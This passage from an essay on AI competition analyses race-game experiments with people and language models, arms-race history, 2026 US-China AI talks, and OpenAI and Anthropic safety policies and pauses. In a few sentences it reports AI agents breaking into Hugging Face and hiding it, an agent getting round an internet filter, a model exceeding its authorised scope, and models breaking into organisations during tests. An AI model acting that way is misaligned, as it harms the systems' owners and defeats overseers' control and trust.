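| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56.4% |

A player who always chose safe development could still lose to a rival who chose unsafe development once, because a lead of half a step is enough to win. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that single unsafe choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback. So even a player who fully trusted the rival had some reason to make one unsafe choice. But that reason can't explain why people chose unsafe development more than half of the time.

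Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitude to risk would affect how often they did so. To measure this attitude, they had each participant first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

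Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90% risk, although the required trust in the table falls from 68% to 3%. The choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race either. The experiment was too small to detect a slight effect of risk level, but a large effect seems unlikely.

People chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The difference in choices was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

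Fernández Domingos and Han could fit an updated evolutionary model to these results only by making imitation very noisy, so that payoffs had little influence on whom developers copied. When developers reliably copy those who earn more, the model predicts that nearly everyone will be unsafe at 10% and nearly everyone safe at 90%, but the pattern in the data is much flatter. The fit therefore gives little support to the sharp boundaries in the original theory.

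### What people's choices followed

After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

The clearest pattern was that unsafe choices followed unsafe choices by the rival. In their fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's previous choice was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe choice by the rival would have a chance of about 65% after an unsafe one. (Strictly, this applies when the player's own last choice was safe and the gap between the companies was average.)

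The preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to the rival's latest move.

The paper's title relies on weaker evidence. In the fullest regression, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development (p = 0.048), but the result was not significant when the player's first-round choice was left out of the predictors (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after rounds in which both players had been safe. After rounds in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates imply that players who were further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. A simpler regression, which estimates a single effect of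 position across all situations, also links being ahead to slightly more unsafe choices. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The link between players' positions in the race and their choices would be hard to interpret even with stronger results, because unsafe choices put players ahead. Reckless players will often take the lead and keep choosing unsafe development, which can hide any caution that leading brings. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions show associations rather than the effect of one move on the next. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

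The experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because all the participants faced the same degree of competition. Testing this would require another group that played alone, or for a smaller prize, or for a prize that did not depend on beating anyone. The participants' frequent unsafe choices could have come as much from wanting the extra money they earned in each round as from wanting to beat a rival.

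In the experiment, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own winnings, and only if the player won or tied, so the results also don't show how people treat shared risk. In the real race, a company that finishes second could still suffer from a disaster the winner causes. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

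People who copy an unsafe rival could be punishing it, as under the grim trigger, trying not to fall behind, or learning from it that unsafe development pays. They might hold back once the rival does if they are punishing it or protecting themselves, but its restraint might make no difference if they have learned that unsafe development pays. The regressions can't separate these explanations, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if players could make promises or check on each other.

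### Earlier contests

Older experiments are better evidence on the effect of competition because some of them varied the winner's share of the prize. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in these contests often take more risks when the winner gets more of the prize, when a risk would improve their position relative to others, or when they are unlikely to win otherwise. The results also depend on the rules, the participants, and whether they have won or lost before, so the size of the effect in one contest is a poor guide to its size in another.

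To see the reasoning behind these results, suppose a contestant is ten points behind with one turn left. A careful move that gains five points cannot win her the game, but a gamble with a 25% chance of gaining fifteen points could. She should take the gamble even if it is just as likely to lose her fifteen points. A leader has the opposite incentive, because an unnecessary gamble can only endanger the lead.

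In the AI race game, unlike the fifteen-point gamble, an unsafe choice always gains a company one and a half steps, but the company may not keep the prize. A trailing player who chooses unsafe development gains speed for certain but lowers the expected value of winning, much like a company that skips tests to release a product sooner. A company that stakes everything on an untried method is more like the contestant with the fifteen-point gamble.

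Few earlier experiments had people race over many rounds. In one, a patent-race experiment that Zizzo published in 2002, players were uncertain about the technology and about how the race would develop. Fernández Domingos and Han built their own repeated race because they found hardly any in which the same risky choice both sped up progress and raised the chance of losing the reward.

In repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, players often return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, and their attitude to risk is usually a poor predictor of how much they cooperate. Both patterns also appeared in the AI race experiment, so people may be responding to a rival much as they do in other repeated games, rather than to anything specific to technology races.

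### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Five were small or fast models, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Han and Fernández Domingos co-wrote the paper, so it extends the same line of research and is not an independent check on it.

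The language models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each group's moves after the first round to predict the next choice from five facts about the race. The last column of the table shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's previous choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's previous choice |
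|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices almost as often as people did, but its choices were only weakly related to its rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices much less often than people did on average, yet its rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it predicted people's. A player's average rate of unsafe choices is therefore a poor guide to how that player would respond to a rival's restraint.

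Some models also reacted to the level of risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% unsafe choices at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. By contrast, GPT-5-nano made between 12% and 15% unsafe choices at all three risk levels.

At those two levels, Claude Opus 5 plays as two players would if they could agree on one policy for both. At 10%, two players who are always unsafe expect 61.2 each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe. At 90%, two who are always unsafe expect only 6.8. But a model playing against its own copy is likely to face choices similar to its own, whereas people had to guess what a stranger would do. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 5 would play safe against a different model that takes more risks.

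Pham and colleagues emphasise that people played in much more varied ways than the models did. A program that grouped similar sequences of play found eleven types. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three types and nearly all of the two Claude models' sequences fell into two. Some difference was to be expected, because the comparison was between hundreds of different people and repeated runs of a single system. Still, the result means that researchers can't substitute copies of one model for a varied group of people when they want to learn how a race would go.

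### Whether the models understood the race

A model can give a valid answer in every round without following the game. To check this, Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the rules and about races in progress:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoffs for one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
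| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but usually got the state of the race wrong. This kind of error matters more in a repeated game than in a single question, because a choice based on the wrong score affects the rest of the game for both players.

Pham and colleagues ran this audit only on the Qwen model, which was not among the seven. The larger models may keep track much better, but the study didn't test that. Their choices therefore may not reflect considered strategies, and a model that often picked the option labelled safe was not necessarily being cautious.

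The wording of the game also affected Qwen's choices. Qwen made no unsafe choices at any level of risk when the game was told as a story about technology, but it chose the unsafe option up to about 33% of the time in other stories with the same rules. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, which letter stood for the safe option affected whether the story made a difference. Neither change altered the payoffs, so a player who understood them would have no reason to choose differently.

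Instructions about character had an even larger effect on the models that received them. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference. The two results don't conflict, because the instruction is closer to an order than to a personality. Anyone who simulates an AI race with language models could get almost any level of recklessness by changing a sentence in the instructions.

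Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. The original imitation model predicts that more competitors make unsafe development more likely to spread. The language models did not become steadily less safe as the number grew:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
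| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

This is a weak test of the prediction, because adding companies also lowered the payoff for playing safe. Three safe companies earn about 0.33 each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each.

In these larger races, the link between a company's position and its risk-taking can be misleading. Without any instruction about character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. With the two boldest characters, the pattern reversed, and leaders made unsafe choices 63% of the time, compared with 50% for companies in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is most likely because the more reckless companies had moved faster and so were more often in the lead.

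## What governments believe about their rivals

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who could respond to what their rival had done in the previous round, governments have to estimate how fast another country is developing AI, and for what purpose. In a stag hunt, that estimate alone can start a race, because a state that expects its rival to race will race itself, and the rival then has good reason to race too, even if it had not planned to. Afterwards each government can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to worry, because neither can observe what the other would have done if nobody had threatened it.

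Advocates of racing usually rely on a belief of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that another country is already racing to AGI or probably will. If the case for racing depends on what the rival does, that suggests a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as in the RAND model.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis asked when states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other. His answer turned on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other:

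| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell them apart** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states arm as aggressors would | States alarm each other, but each can be safe without overpowering the other |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression is tempting | Safest, because states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

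People who expect a race to superintelligence put AI in the top left-hand cell. They think that the first developer could overpower everyone else, and that the same chips can be used to train a system that designs weapons or to schedule a hospital's appointments. The first claim is disputed. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

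The second claim is harder to dispute, and some arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 65% likely to hold back, and needs to be 60% sure before it does the same, as in the RAND illustration with c at 20. It then learns that the rival is building an enormous data centre. A racing country would certainly build one. A country interested mainly in putting AI to everyday use might build one 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival will hold back falls to

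(0.65 × 0.7) / (0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 1) ≈ 57%.

The government now races, although the data centre was only weak evidence and the government interpreted it correctly. If the rival was building for everyday use, a race that neither side wanted has begun. An inspector who could establish what the data centre was for would have prevented that race.

A government may race even if it knows that its rival would rather both held back. The rival will still race if it distrusts the government. If the government thinks there is a 50% chance of such distrust, it can be only 50% sure that the rival will hold back, so it races as well.

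### The German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, a supply of uranium and an early start.

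But early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that August. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, while Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much. American physicists had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by December 1942, which German physicists never did.

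In late 1944, an American intelligence mission examined captured papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because he feared Germany would build one, left that December. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project on grounds of conscience. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

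This case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can help start a huge programme, and that the programme can continue after the belief is gone. By 1944 the United States had other uses for a bomb, including the war against Japan. The comparison with AI is limited, because the United States and Germany were at war and the American government would have wanted the bomb even if it had known that Germany wasn't building one. Mutual restraint was therefore never a realistic option.

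American fears of a race to build the atomic bomb helped start one with the Soviet Union, though not with Germany, which didn't know about the American project. In April 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb. Soviet spies soon supplied much better evidence. An AI developer that stops publishing or keeps its best model to itself could alarm its rivals in the same way, whatever its reasons.

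### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

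Satellite photographs corrected the error. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the actual number was 4. The 1958 estimate had described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what the Soviet government would build. It is easy to make a similar mistake about AI, since the number of chips a country owns limits what it can train but doesn't reveal what it intends to train.

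The missile gap is a better example of a self-fulfilling belief than the German bomb, though an imperfect one. The American build-up created a real gap in America's favour, and the Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 missiles of its own by about 1970. But the United States built most of its missiles after its government learned that the Soviet lead was imaginary, so fear of that lead can't have been the only cause. The military services also wanted the missiles, and manufacturers wanted the orders. The Soviet Union had a separate reason to catch up, because it had been forced to back down over Cuba in 1962.

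A weaker rival may exaggerate its progress to gain respect or deter an attack, as Khrushchev did, but if the stronger one believes the boasts, it will speed up. A Chinese company trying to impress investors could prompt the same reaction in Washington by announcing a plan to build superintelligence. The false belief would also be harder to correct today, because satellites can't measure AI capabilities.

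### Talk of a race as a cause

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that if expectations can start a race, so can whatever creates them. They thought the language of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make it harder for governments to talk to each other. A real race would add the danger of conflict. They suggested that researchers instead describe AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

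Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then the story had become the more specific claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence and that whoever got there first would dominate the world. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race, and warned that American policy based on the claim could provoke one.

American institutions adopted the story. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The comparison is unfortunate, because the original project was racing against a programme that had stalled. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. Some who tell the story also profit from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has argued against rules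 on copyrighted material by warning that they would hurt America in its race with China.

Nobody has measured how much of the competition such talk causes. Companies would be spending heavily on AI for profit even if no politician had ever mentioned China, and a government may talk about a race because its intelligence services report one. Talk should matter most to a government that is already close to switching between restraint and racing. In the data-centre example, a fall in trust of only eight percentage points was enough to cause the switch. But persuading a government that its rival isn't racing, when it is, gives the rival a head start.

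### What China appears to want

China's official policy is the best evidence that it is pursuing wide adoption of AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through industry, public services and daily life. The plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI. This fits the view of Kyle Chan and of Rendall and colleagues that China isn't racing to superintelligence, or at least not yet.

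Chinese companies provide most of the evidence on the other side. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence alongside investments of more than $53 billion. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited his plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The money is weaker evidence than the roadmap, since Alibaba had promised it for cloud computing and AI infrastructure, which a company would also need to sell ordinary AI services.

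VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A country in that position might race if it thought the prize was worth it, but McGuire is describing an opportunity, which doesn't establish that the Chinese government has chosen to pursue it.

Chip purchases are the most ambiguous evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. He also judges that China is probably many years behind in this effort, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country racing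 to build AGI would presumably want every good chip it could get, but one preparing for a long contest might accept slower progress now to become independent of American suppliers.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is concentrating on AI adoption while some Chinese companies aim for AGI. This offers limited reassurance, because the state could redirect those companies if it decided that superintelligence was within reach, and the data centres it needs for adoption would give it a head start. It could also have a secret programme. Even if China is not racing now, American behaviour could change its policy.

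### From a dialogue to "joint guardrails"

The American and Chinese governments were talking about AI throughout the period when American officials called it a race. People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May. It also complains that American politicians and companies had since been spreading "false narratives" about Chinese AI. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue within about ten days of Trump's mid-September refusal to slow down.

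On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical, though the Chinese one uses the name "AI Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange for November rather than by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which doesn't appear in the Chinese text.

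The incident channel addresses the danger in a security dilemma that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have suspected the American government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need a way to prove that an incident was an accident, because a government that had launched an attack would use the channel to deny it.

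Differences between the two accounts grew after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI | Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military use | Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major operation should start without human involvement | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military use |

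The Chinese column follows Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no agreement on either subject. Trump gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

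A spoken agreement can still be useful, but this one does not specify what counts as a "major" operation or how much a person has to be involved. Those details matter because a country can gain by cheating. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Biden and Xi had agreed two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower and clearer promise.

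The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, including those on Chinese use of computing power in overseas data centres. A day later, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called American export controls "economic coercion" and promised to do whatever was necessary to protect China's interests. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments presented their measures as defensive, much as Jervis would have expected. The controls also push China towards self-sufficiency, and Trump himself said that if America didn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

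By late November, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Nothing they had spelled out would limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

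### How much the statements reveal

Taken at face value, the statements fit different games:

| Statement | Games it fits |
|---|---|
| Trump in September: America leads and will keep leading | Deadlock, or either of the games below if he was refusing only to slow down alone |
| Trump in November: the technology "may be too super", so the two countries need joint guardrails | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
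| Bessent in November: exchange methods of testing models, but keep the American lead | Stag hunt on accidents, prisoner's dilemma or deadlock on capabilities |
| Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, in October and November: agree on common rules and keep AI under human control | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |

Bessent's position is the most coherent of the four, because he treats preventing accidents and building capabilities as separate games. In ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Two countries can share these goals while racing to build the strongest systems.

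The Chinese statements are weaker evidence about the race than they seem. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang calls for worldwide rules and standards, and for the two countries to develop AI together. Neither he nor Xi asked for slower development. A country that is behind could welcome safety rules while it catches up and still object strongly to a pause that froze the American lead.

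Peaceful statements are poor evidence of what a country plans to do. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to defect may still want the other to cooperate, and so has reason to promise cooperation. In the RAND stag hunt with c at 20, a country that plans to race gets 62 if its rival holds back and 50 if its rival races. A country that plans to hold back gets 70 if its rival does too and 38 if its rival races. Whichever it plans, it gains by persuading its rival to hold back, so it will call for mutual restraint, and the rival learns little from the call. The same is true in a prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock.

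By this reasoning, an aggressive statement ought to be more informative, since telling a rival that you will race only encourages it to race. But leaders also speak to voters, investors and their own companies. When Trump refused to slow down, he was answering American reporters' questions about an American executive's essay, and his officials were in talks with China within days. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and on his return he announced guardrails. These positions are consistent if he objects to worldwide rules but not to a deal with Xi. It is also possible that his view of the risks was changing, or that he hadn't settled on one.

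Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, though they rarely point to a single game. American chip controls reduce sales, so the government evidently values staying ahead highly, but that is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, with deadlock, and with a stag hunt in which Washington doesn't trust Beijing. Chinese companies give away strong models, which would be odd if the country expected a decisive advantage from keeping them secret, but it also makes sense for a follower that wants to take customers from the leader. A government that opened its largest data centres to foreign inspectors would reveal much more, because a country planning to race in secret would lose far more by admitting them than a country planning to hold back.

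## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies have given better evidence of their preferences than governments have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on what they would do if a rival took fewer precautions, and in 2026 both stopped or delayed valuable work while competitors continued theirs. A company would not do that if racing were its dominant strategy, so the prisoner's dilemma might be the wrong model. But the companies may have paused only because carelessness had begun to harm them.

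### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" capability level, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create new ways of causing such harm, must have them during development too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

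Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Its weakest condition concerns overall risk. Because risks overlap, that condition is easiest to meet when a rival has already made the world dangerous.

The promise to remain more protective offers better protection. Suppose a rival releases a system with safeguards of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI lowers its own from 0.8 to 0.6. A rival with the same rule couldn't use this to justify going below 0.5, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. So two companies that followed the rule correctly could not drag each other down to zero, as equal teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But each company judges for itself whether the other's safeguards are comparable, and if each sincerely believes the other is less careful, both can keep lowering their standards.

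The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The race models predict this, but a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, and a test that runs overnight may replace weeks of manual work. Judging whether safety had suffered would require knowing which dangers the shorter reviews missed.

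### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise and later withdrew it. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to recklessly cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

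Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer promised to pause. The policy blames "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful ones "would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy also admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for a race to the bottom it expected, much as a government in a stag hunt might arm because it expects its neighbour to.

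In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
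- Some of the protections it would need at higher levels were impossible for one company. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Only the last two reasons have much to do with other people's conduct, and only the one about careless rivals concerns competition. Better tests would help with the first reason even if Anthropic had no competitors. In public, though, the company emphasized competition most. Firstpost quotes a statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

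The argument also assumes that the companies overtaking Anthropic would be less careful than Anthropic. If they were equally careful, a pause would harm Anthropic's business but not the world. The promise may also have been useful because of its effect on rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes slow others by credibly committing to caution. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act.

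They nevertheless came to prefer the new policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports.

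An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic will still delay a model. The last row of the table is an inference from what the appendix leaves out:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Matching result in the models |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | A leader can spend its lead on safety |
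| All competitors near the frontier can make such a case | Match their level of safety, and delay if necessary | Restraint is the best reply to restraint |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Companies adopt safety work that costs them little |
| A careless competitor is close | Nothing | Racing is the best reply to racing |

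A player would choose these rules in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they include a promise to delay when everyone else is being careful.

However, the promise is hard to trigger. It applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic must also have strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. Clear leads have also been rare, since the top model usually changes within weeks. Anthropic kept the appendix in the version that took effect in July.

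### Pauses while rivals carried on

The new policy left Anthropic free to pause, which the company made explicit in April. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. The table is based on the companies' own announcements, except for the shelved release, which the Wall Street Journal reported. A model gets its basic abilities from pretraining, then learns by trial and error in a later stage called reinforcement learning.

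| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent in training got round an internet filter |
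| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks, announced in August | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

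All but one of these decisions followed an accident or a worrying test, which suggests the companies were protecting themselves. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company 10 in lost progress and sales, and lowers the chance of another break-in by 4 percentage points. If a break-in would cost the company more than 250 in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, pausing for those two weeks is in its own interest whatever its rivals do, even if it doesn't care about anyone else's losses.

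The pauses contradict the claim that a company can never slow down alone, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it can't slow down for long. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two weeks of progress is about half a point. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved a release and stopped most work with tools with no set end date. But it had a commercial motive to do so, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

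Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the hardest to explain as self-protection, because no incident forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said the company would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic had also started to train sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

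Six weeks is about 1.6 points on the index, but the true loss is probably less because smaller research projects continued. Some of the work also benefits Anthropic, because a stolen model would be a commercial disaster. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the company's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks doesn't prove much, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

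Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is thus between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. This is to be expected if restraint puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone and is much more attractive when others join in. The pattern fits both a prisoner's dilemma in which caution has some private benefits and a stag hunt in which the players have little trust in each other.

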